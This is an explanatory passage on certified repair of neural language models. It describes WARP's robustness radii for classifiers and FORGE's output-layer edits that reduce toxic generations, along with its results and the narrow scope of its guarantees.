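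*WARP* defines a region around hidden vectors instead of text. After repairing a text classifier, it computes a radius around each corrected sentence's vector within which the label can't change. For one sentiment classifier, the repair corrected all 108 listed sentences and raised accuracy on new adversarial sentences from 22.3% to 69.0%, but accuracy on ordinary text fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. An engineer can check whether a particular rewording falls within the radius, but there is no proof that all rewordings do.

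### A repair with certificates for generated text

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of repair to models that generate text. It aims to stop a model from writing toxic text about particular groups of people, and uses an automatic toxicity classifier in place of a specification. One version edits only the output layer, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every token. The scores are linear in this layer's weights, as in the last-layer repairs of small classifiers.

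The repair works through a generated sentence in five steps:

1. Find the first point at which the toxicity score exceeds 0.1.
2. Remove each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the toxicity.
3. Try the 30 highest-scoring tokens in its place and use the classifier to sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. Solve for a small weight change that makes the best acceptable token outscore the leading toxic ones by at least 0.1. Further constraints preserve the model's choices on neutral prompts and in sentences already repaired.
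5. Generate the sentence again, and undo the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

The solver found a solution every time. On 1,886 other prompts, this version reduced average toxicity by 71% to 90% across five models with up to about three billion parameters. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 20%. Another version, which uses AlphaEdit's projection instead, reduced toxicity by 71% to 94%, usually with a smaller rise in perplexity, but it doesn't certify individual token choices.

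The certificates are much narrower than these results. For GPT-2, nine of the 42 training prompts needed a repair, so the proof of corrected behaviour covers nine prompts. The proof also holds only if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. A score lead of 0.1 makes the acceptable token only about 1.1 times as likely as a toxic one, so a model that samples tokens at random, as many chatbots do, could still choose the toxic one almost as often.

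The limit on toxicity is also loose. Each accepted change may raise the score by up to 0.02, and the method allows up to 15 repairs per prompt, so the guarantee permits a total rise of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hsu and colleagues leave guarantees for prompts outside the repair set to future work.
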